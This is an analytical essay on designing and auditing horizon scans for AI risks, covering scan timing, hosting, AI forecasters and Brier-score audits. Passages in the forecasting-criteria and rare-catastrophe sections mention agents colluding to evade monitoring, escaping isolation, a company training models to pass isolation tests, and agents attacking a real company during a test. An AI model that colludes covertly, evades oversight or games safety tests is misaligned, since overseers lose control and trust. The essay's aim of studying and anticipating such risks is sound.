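An annual list of risks can be out of date before anyone uses it. In March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, reported that the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent on the test. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. Benchmark scores don't measure danger, but if a panel had rejected a risk in March because models couldn't handle unfamiliar environments, that reason would no longer have held by November.

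A full scan every six months seems a fair compromise, because a panel that met much more often would have little time to look for new signals. Between scans, a few members could meet monthly, as British officials do to discuss infections that may pass between animals and people. Every item should also leave the list on a set date unless the panel scores it again.

The calendar has to allow for the time it takes to build a test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so they leave a safety buffer before a model could reach a dangerous level. They measure the buffer in months or in "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of computing power for improvements in efficiency. If a test takes three months to build, evaluators have to start while the danger still seems more than three months away. A buffer measured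 in months becomes too short if progress speeds up, so the panel also needs triggers for an early review:

| Trigger | What the panel would score again |
|---|---|
| A model passes a score on a benchmark that the panel chose in advance | Items the panel rejected because models lacked the ability |
| An incident or near miss occurs that no item covers | A new item, and any item it would displace |
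| A company gives a model new tools, releases it to new users or removes a safeguard | The probability of related risks and the share of harm a test would avert |
| A test result differs greatly from the panel's estimate | Every item that relied on the same assumption |

The third trigger is easy to overlook because the model may not have changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a system tested with restricted access may pose different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools.

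If nobody checks the triggers, they may achieve as little as WHO's decision tree for new diseases had achieved by 2018. One named person should therefore check them every month and record each decision, including decisions to do nothing. The second trigger is also prone to recall bias, but if the panel scores the new item alongside those it would displace, members at least have to consider what they would give up.

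### Time for dangers that are not on the list

*International Agreements on AI Safety* argues that nobody can anticipate every harmful scenario or every capability that could cause one. The panel should therefore leave some testing time unassigned, much as WHO reserved a place for Disease X. None of the earlier scans shows how large this share should be, but twenty per cent would be a reasonable start because it leaves most of the time for the listed risks.

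Evaluators could spend half of the reserved time on open-ended testing, exploring a model without a particular danger in mind and following up anything odd. They could spend the other half testing items chosen at random from those the panel rejected. This would start to show how often the panel rejects real dangers, which the annual conservation scan has never measured. If 10 per cent of the rejected items were real and the tests always detected them, five random tests would have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 20 tests an 88 per cent chance. After a few rounds, the organisers could adjust the share of time they reserve, based on whether evaluators had found more serious problems per week in that time or through the listed tests.

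### Who should run it

An AI company, a government institute or an independent body could host the scan, but none does well on all three of access, independence and power to act.

| Host | Access | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Best, but only to its own models | Weak | Can change or delay a model at once |
| Government institute | Several companies' models, if they cooperate or the law requires it | Free of the companies, but not of ministers | Can advise regulators and may get legal powers |
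| Independent body | Depends on invitations or contracts | Strong if its funding is secure | Little beyond publishing its findings |

The main objection to having a company host the scan is the conflict of interest. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that AI companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below their thresholds. A company that ran the scan could act even earlier by leaving an inconvenient risk off the list. It would also see little of what its competitors find.

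A government institute has a wider view. Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as the largest government team working on AI safety and security, and it has had early access to frontier models, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. But ministers narrowed its focus to security in 2025, so it might have trouble including risks outside security in a scan. An independent body could list any risk, though companies might not tell it much.

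Dividing the work seems better than choosing one host. England already does this for medicines, where the Innovation Observatory runs the scan and NICE deals with the results. For AI, an independent body could run the panel and publish the list. A government institute could be the list's named user, collect the companies' confidential results and decide which tests it should run. Companies would respond to the items that only they can test. This arrangement depends on companies sharing their results, so without a legal duty to share them, it could fail at the first serious disagreement.

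An international list would be slower to produce. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, suggests that the United Nations produce scientific reports on AI with member states closely involved, in a cycle that could last several years. Governments might trust such reports more if they had helped write them, but a list that takes years would come too late to help evaluators decide what to test next month.

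### AI systems as scanners

AI systems can read far more than a panel can. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (2025) describes open-source tools under development for health scans, where the grey literature is too large for people to search thoroughly. But foresight teams rarely use AI agents to collect and analyse information continuously, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025). Of the experts surveyed, 39 per cent named saving time as a benefit of AI.

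*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could spot early signs of research trends. It chose 25 AI research topics that were well established by 2024 and identified 66 early signs of them, such as a little-known method that later became popular. Seven AI systems then looked for these signs using only evidence available before 2024. The best result covered 18.5 per cent of them. The systems often drifted off the topic or gave answers that were too broad or too narrow, and extra searching helped only up to a point. The scoring may be a little harsh, since a good suggestion counted as wrong if it wasn't among the 66. Still, a panel that relied on these systems alone would probably miss many early signs.

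AI does better at producing a wide range of possibilities. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had AI agents work step by step through the possible consequences of four products, including a companion chatbot and an AI toy. After 30 runs per product, the agents had identified 27 to 47 distinct risks for each product. Human experts found fewer, and theirs were less likely to affect society as a whole, but other experts judged them more probable. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using agents to widen the search and people to judge the results. This is a sensible division of labour, though the study measured what experts thought of the risks, and nobody yet knows which of them will happen.

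AI systems can also estimate probabilities. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The result still justifies putting an AI forecast next to the panel's own estimate when an item has a clear outcome and deadline. It is weaker evidence about how well AI systems forecast vague or distant dangers, and someone still has to think of the questions to forecast.

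The greatest danger in using AI scanners is that they may all make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts from three older models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If individual errors are similar in size, averaging three such models would reduce the expected squared error only to 85 per cent of a single model's, while averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it to 47 per cent of a single person's. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But models from three companies clearly don't provide three independent forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a trade-off between the individual errors of people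 and the systematic errors of models.

All three of Spiro's models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. If a scanner overestimated the likelihood of some kinds of danger more than others, it would change the order of the list.

A scan's sources can skew its list of risks. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* argues that most online reports about the risks of AI agents come from companies selling protection, so they focus on the most lucrative risks rather than the most likely ones. An AI scanner that treated frequent mentions as evidence of importance would repeat that bias. The scanner's developer may also have an interest in the result, because the list could lead to tests of the developer's own models.

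People should therefore submit their items before they see any from an AI system, and the organisers should label the AI's suggestions from the start. The conservation scan's organisers had no chance to label them. AI systems should not vote on the final list, and they are little help in deciding what the scan is for. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) notes that setting goals requires value judgements, so AI should inform that discussion without replacing it.

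### The case against a central list

If every evaluator follows one list, they will all miss the dangers it omits. Suppose each team has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a particular danger. Three teams that choose their tests independently would all overlook it 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). If they all followed a single panel that was as likely to overlook it as one team, all three would miss it 30 per cent of the time. A better panel would lower that figure, but to match three independent teams it would have to overlook the danger less than a tenth as often as one team does.

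A central list could also make the field complacent. Ziosi and colleagues mention a warning that catalogues of risks can seem complete when they are not. Companies might prepare their models only for the listed tests. Anyone who wanted to keep a danger off the list would need to influence only one panel.

These are good objections, but they assume that evaluators would look in different places without coordination. Evaluators read the same papers and respond to the same incidents, so they may well overlook the same danger, as the compilers of WHO's list and four others did with poxviruses. If Schneier on Security is right that commercial interest shapes much of the published work, evaluators may also concentrate on a few dangers that are profitable to study. They could then waste scarce access to a new model by running nearly the same test several times.

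A central list of risks to evaluate first seems worth having as long as it doesn't determine all the testing. Funders could limit the list to about half of the field's testing capacity and let evaluators choose what to test with the rest. The Carnegie Endowment similarly favours several complementary efforts over a single one. Once a year, the organisers could give the same longlist to a second panel with different members. If the two panels chose mostly different items, evaluators would know not to rely heavily on either list.

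## How the forecasts could be audited

An audit compares what a panel predicted with what later happened. Reviewers of the conservation and health scans had to interpret imprecisely worded predictions, so an AI panel should settle how an auditor will mark its forecasts before it scores anything. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the same problem at AI companies, which don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra worries that plans for outsiders to verify and audit AI safety are therefore advancing faster than the science.

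### From a vague risk to three dated questions

Suppose a panel lists the risk that AI agents will work together without their operators noticing. Almost any odd log file could confirm that, and nothing could refute it. The panel could replace it with three questions, each with its own resolution criterion:

| Question | Deadline | What counts as yes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can released models do it? | 30 June 2027 | In at least 10 of 100 test runs, agents pass each other instructions for getting round a restriction and standard monitoring misses it | The UK AI Security Institute or METR, in a published report |
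| Has it happened in ordinary use? | 31 December 2027 | At least one case outside a test, lasting 24 hours or more before a person noticed | The company running the agents, or a regulator, in a public statement |
| Has it caused serious harm? | 31 December 2028 | Losses of at least $10 million from one case | A court or a regulator |

Small differences in wording can change which incidents count. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would not have counted under the second question because the agents were taking part in a test, even though they attacked a real company. If the organisers want such a case to count, they could write "affecting any computer outside the test" instead. Trying the criteria on past incidents is an easy way to find these problems before the forecasts begin.

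The organisers also have to decide how to resolve a question when nothing is reported. If nobody runs the test by June 2027, the first question should be void. If no company reports a case by the end of that year, the second resolves as "no". A company may have kept a case quiet, so an auditor should read that answer as "no public case".

Sometimes no official body can decide whether a forecast came true. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large 2022 forecasting contest, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. A single named judge can give a clear answer, but may decline to answer or use an unusual definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question that depends on whether more than half of an expert panel will agree that AGI exists.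 The institute defines AGI by how well and how cheaply a system does the work of skilled professionals. A panel vote relies less on one person, though it still measures what the panel believes.

### The Brier score

Once a question resolves, the auditor can score the forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a panellist gives the three questions 60, 20 and 5 per cent, and only the first comes true. The scores are (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.05² = 0.0025, an average of about 0.07. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

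Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The table shows the expected scores of three answers from a panellist who thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance, under the Brier score and under a simpler rule that uses the gap without squaring it. Lower scores are better.

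| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If an audit scores each forecast by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the danger occurs, 0 if it doesn't), panellists get the best expected score by answering zero for any danger they think less likely than not. A panel scored this way would learn to give all such dangers a probability of zero.

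A Brier score means little by itself, because some questions are much easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of someone who correctly predicts that the sun will rise tomorrow. The auditor should compare the panel with other forecasters who answered the same questions, and with a simple rule such as assuming that nothing changes.

The organisers can now cheaply compare their forecasts with those of AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse, so the organisers would have to choose systems with a good record.

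### Calibration

A panel is well calibrated if the events it calls 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. To check this, an auditor groups the forecasts by probability and counts how many came true. If the panel gave 50 events a 20 per cent chance and 25 happened, it underestimated the risk; if only two happened, it overestimated it. Small groups can give misleading results, because if 20 independent events each have a 10 per cent chance, there is a 12 per cent chance that none will happen.

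Good calibration isn't enough to make a panel useful. A panel that gave every item the base rate as its probability would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between the items.

If a panel consistently errs in one direction, the organisers can correct for it. Bright Line Watch, an academic group that monitors American democracy, does this in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, which gives its experts' median forecasts alongside versions adjusted for their known pessimism. The adjustment assumes that the experts will keep making the same mistake, which is doubtful when the subject changes as quickly as AI.

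### Auditing a list

A shortlist needs a different check because it divides items into listed and unlisted. Suppose a scan collects 80 candidates and shortlists 15, and an auditor later checks all 80.

| | Materialised | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Not listed | 8 | 57 | 65 |
| Total | 14 | 66 | 80 |

Precision, the share of listed items that materialised, is 6 out of 15, or 40 per cent. Recall, the share of materialised items that were on the list, is 6 out of 14, or 43 per cent. Of the 80 items on the longlist, 14 materialised, a base rate of 17.5 per cent, so a listed item was 2.3 times as likely to materialise as one drawn at random from the longlist.

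The panel's list would improve probability forecasts only slightly. If the panel had given every listed item a probability of 40 per cent and every other item 12 per cent, matching the rates at which they actually occurred, its Brier score would have been 0.133. Giving all 80 items the base rate would have scored 0.144.

One list is also a small sample. Choosing 15 items at random would produce six or more hits only about 2 per cent of the time, so the panel probably has some skill, but one list is too few to tell how much. The 95 per cent range around the list's precision runs from roughly 15 to 65 per cent, which is slightly below the base rate to nearly four times as high. Pooling five lists with the same precision would narrow the range to about 29 to 51 per cent. Pooling years works only if the organisers keep the criteria steady, and it gives false confidence if one large incident confirms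 several items.

Auditing the forecasts requires following up the whole longlist, which the 2019 review of the first conservation scan did not do. An AI panel should write resolution criteria for all 80 items, including the ones it expects to reject. This is tedious, and the panel may be tempted to write careless criteria for the rejects, so it should draft all the criteria before anyone votes.

Even a full longlist contains only the dangers people proposed. If six more dangers that nobody had proposed occurred, recall would fall from 43 to 30 per cent. Someone outside the panel should therefore search for surprises every year and add them to the count. The search should be equally thorough for listed and unlisted dangers, because the British records of invasive species showed how easily people find what they are looking for.

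### Rare catastrophes

Counting how often forecast events happen is a poor way to audit forecasts of the dangers that matter most. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 2 per cent chance over five years and another gives it 10 per cent. If it doesn't happen, the first forecaster gave that outcome a 98 per cent chance and the second gave it 90 per cent. An auditor who initially thought them equally credible should now favour the first by only 52 to 48. To favour the first by 20 to one, the auditor would need both forecasters to give these same odds for about 35 independent catastrophes, none of which happened.

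The catastrophe estimates from the Delphi study of 272 experts will be hard to audit when they expire in 2030. If no catastrophe has occurred by then, that would be weak evidence that the experts were too worried about any one of the study's 24 risks. The risks also overlap too much to count as independent.

The usual remedy is to score forecasts of leading indicators, which are measures of more frequent events that should come before a catastrophe. For an escape by AI agents, these might be the number of near misses, the number of failed isolation tests and the time it takes staff to notice a breach. They could provide dozens of observations a year, enough to check the forecasts' calibration.

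The weakness is that someone has to judge how the indicators relate to the catastrophe. Escapes might become more common while the harm from each one falls, or a company might train its models to pass the isolation tests that the panel counts. A forecaster who predicts near misses very well may also misjudge how many of them would end in disaster.

The organisers should also weight each question by its possible harm. Otherwise, a panel that is right about ten minor frauds but wrong about one catastrophe can still have a respectable Brier score. Forecasters still do best by being honest as long as the organisers set the weights in advance.

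### Warnings that prevent the harm

The panel can make its forecasts conditional on action, so that a prevented danger, such as unregulated fishing in the Arctic, is not counted as a false alarm. For the second question about agents, it might give a 30 per cent chance if companies keep their present monitoring and a 5 per cent chance if they begin to record and check every message between agents.

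If the companies adopt the checks and no case appears, the auditor scores the 5 per cent forecast, which assumed the checks, and sets aside the 30 per cent forecast, which assumed none. This avoids penalising the panel unfairly, but it leaves the forecast that prompted the companies to act untested. Comparing companies that adopted the checks with those that didn't helps little, because the companies that adopt them may be those with the most dangerous models.

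For a fairer comparison, the user could draw lots when two items tie for the last testing slot, then record what became of each. After enough draws, the auditor could see whether the tested items caused less harm. It would take many years to collect enough ties. The method suits minor items near the bottom of the list, because nobody should draw lots over a danger that might kill thousands of people.

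### Questions that never resolve

Some questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction this century, won't resolve in time to be useful. Reciprocal scoring replaces the unknown outcome with another group's answer. The organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters, keep them apart, and ask each person to predict the other group's median. If someone predicts 4 per cent and the other group's median is 6 per cent, the squared error is 0.02², or 0.0004. Since the groups can't confer, the best strategy is usually to work out the most defensible answer and expect the other group to reach it too.

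Reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other people's forecasts, gives them a reason to take a distant question seriously, but it also rewards agreement. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Under reciprocal scoring, a participant who privately thought the chance was 40 per cent would have done best by predicting the low figure. The method therefore penalises people with unusual knowledge, whose views are the most useful to a horizon scan. An AI panel could use it for distant questions, but shouldn't treat a good score as evidence of accuracy.

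Other questions fail for ordinary reasons, such as a benchmark closing or a regulator changing its definitions. The organisers may have to annul these questions, but they shouldn't delete them. Otherwise a panel could improve its score by finding fault with the questions it was about to get wrong. Bright Line Watch keeps annulled questions on display so that its record is complete.

### The 2022 tournament

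The largest test of forecasts about catastrophic risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. They worked through four stages between June and October 2022, and the organisers rewarded them for arguments that helped others forecast well, as *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains.

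By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that later occurred. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
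| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as four yes-or-no questions, these figures give a Brier score of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both groups would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Experts did worse on some climate technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen.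 Their lead on AI may therefore come from general optimism about technology as well as special knowledge.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did considerably better, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. An audit of an AI panel should include both rules, because a panel that can't beat them adds little on questions with a measurable trend. Such a panel might still be valuable for dangers that have no trend yet.

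In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated a useful trend line from past Brier scores, projecting that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute reported probable parity in July 2026, a few months earlier than projected and well within the range.

The tournament also weakens the case for judging people's long-range forecasts, including those about extinction, by their short-range accuracy. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various long-term risks. Only 38 questions had resolved, many of them about unlikely events or slow trends, so a link could still appear when the next set resolves in 2030.

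### The continuing panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy think tank staff.

Asking the same people again shows who changes their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* suggests that this may help separate real changes of belief from noise, which is hard when each survey recruits a new sample. In spring 2026, the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters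 started lower and moved further, as one would expect if recent progress had surprised them more.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several forecasts with what followed:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
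| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark | Todd, more optimistic than most, expected 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd sits on the panel and chose which forecasts to discuss, so this isn't a full audit, but nearly all the errors are in the same direction. The largest was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median date was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

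### Do forecasts of harm share the error?

Forecasts of harm only partly share this error, because harm depends on how people use an ability as well as on when it arrives. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would gain some ability by the end of 2026, and a 20 per cent chance of serious harm if it did. Ignoring other routes to the harm, the forecast chance of serious harm is 2 per cent. Once the ability arrives, that chance rises tenfold to 20 per cent by the forecaster's own figures.

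That correction is only as accurate as the 20 per cent figure it relies on. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on economic output or employment by now. People can therefore badly underestimate what AI can do and still judge its wider effects fairly well. This is only mildly reassuring about deliberate attacks, because an attack may need only one group with the right tool, whereas an economy changes when millions of firms reorganise their work.

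The Forecasting Research Institute forecast AI's abilities separately from the harm they might cause in a study of biological risk released in July 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 matched such a team within months of their answers.

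By the forecasters' own estimates, the risk soon rose to 1.5 per cent, five times their starting figure. They also thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring it back down to 0.4 per cent. Nobody can yet say whether 1.5 per cent was right, because a quiet year was very likely in any case. But readers could use the conditional figures to update when the ability arrived early. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their 272 experts to forecast ability and harm separately, so readers cannot update those results in the same way.

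For each danger, a panel should estimate when AI will be able to cause the harm and, separately, how likely the harm is after that. The record of past forecasts suggests moving the expected date earlier, but it doesn't justify multiplying every forecast of harm by the same factor.

### Who should do the judging

The panel should seal its forecasts on the day it makes them. It could deposit the longlist, scores and criteria with an outside body, such as a university library, and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The panel can then keep dangerous details private without being able to rewrite them later.

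The judges shouldn't know which items the panel listed. An independent organiser could put all 80 items into the same format, shuffle them and give each one to two judges. If the judges disagree about an item, a third can decide, and the auditor should publish the results with disputed items counted as hits and again with them counted as misses. In the earlier example, counting two disputed hits among the listed items as misses would lower precision from 40 to 27 per cent.

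Blinding works poorly if the shortlist is well known. Judges from neighbouring fields are less likely to remember it, although they may understand the evidence less well. The organisers could ask the judges afterwards to guess which items were on the list. If the judges guess much better than chance, readers should put less trust in their decisions.

### What METR could not publish

Many questions about frontier AI depend on evidence that only companies hold. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic shows what an auditor can do with unusually good access, and the limits of how useful that access is to everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal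 data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

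A forecast that depends on whether AI has doubled the speed of research would be hard to audit. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A resolution criterion would have to name the index, the dates and the method of analysis, or two honest auditors could give opposite answers.

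Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. METR's evaluators report in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might worsen the danger METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered.

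METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silence, but it is a marked change from the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies and stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The subject matter probably explains the difference. An evaluator can often describe a model's bad behaviour without helping a competitor, but evidence about how fast a company does research comes close to showing competitors how to match it.

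Access can also shrink during an audit. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

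Redaction could be less of a problem for an audit of a scan, because for most items the public needs only a yes or no and the general type of evidence. Before the forecasts begin, the auditor and the company should agree which records will settle each question, so that the company can't withdraw them if the answer looks awkward. A second auditor could review the same unredacted evidence and state whether it supports the verdict. The company could also agree to release the evidence after two or three years, when it would be less useful to competitors. These measures all depend on the company's consent unless the law gives auditors a right to the records.

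### Did the list change any decisions?

Auditors need to check whether the list changed decisions separately from whether it was accurate, and they can begin this check within months. An accurate scan is useless if its user would have run the same tests anyway, while one strange item on a poor list could still be valuable if it leads someone to find a serious flaw.

The user should write down its testing plan before it sees the list. Suppose the plan contains 12 tests, and the user replaces three of them after reading the list. If one of the new tests finds a problem and the company adds a safeguard, the list has probably helped, even if most of the panel's long-range forecasts turn out to be wrong. The auditor should also have someone eventually run the three dropped tests, since one of them might have found a worse problem.

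A user who wants to justify the scan's budget could bias this comparison by leaving an obvious test out of the plan and then crediting the list with adding it. To guard against this, the auditor could ask evaluators who haven't seen the list to write a plan for the same models, and count only the additions that appear in neither plan.

Some of the panel's forecasts are about companies' decisions, and these can be checked quickly. To rank tests by the value of their results, the panel has to estimate how likely a company is to act on a worrying result. Suppose the panel has assumed 75 per cent, but companies have acted on nine of 20 worrying results, or 45 per cent. In the example of the three invented risks, using 45 per cent would cut the value of testing for B from 2 to 1.2, only slightly more than the value of another test for A.
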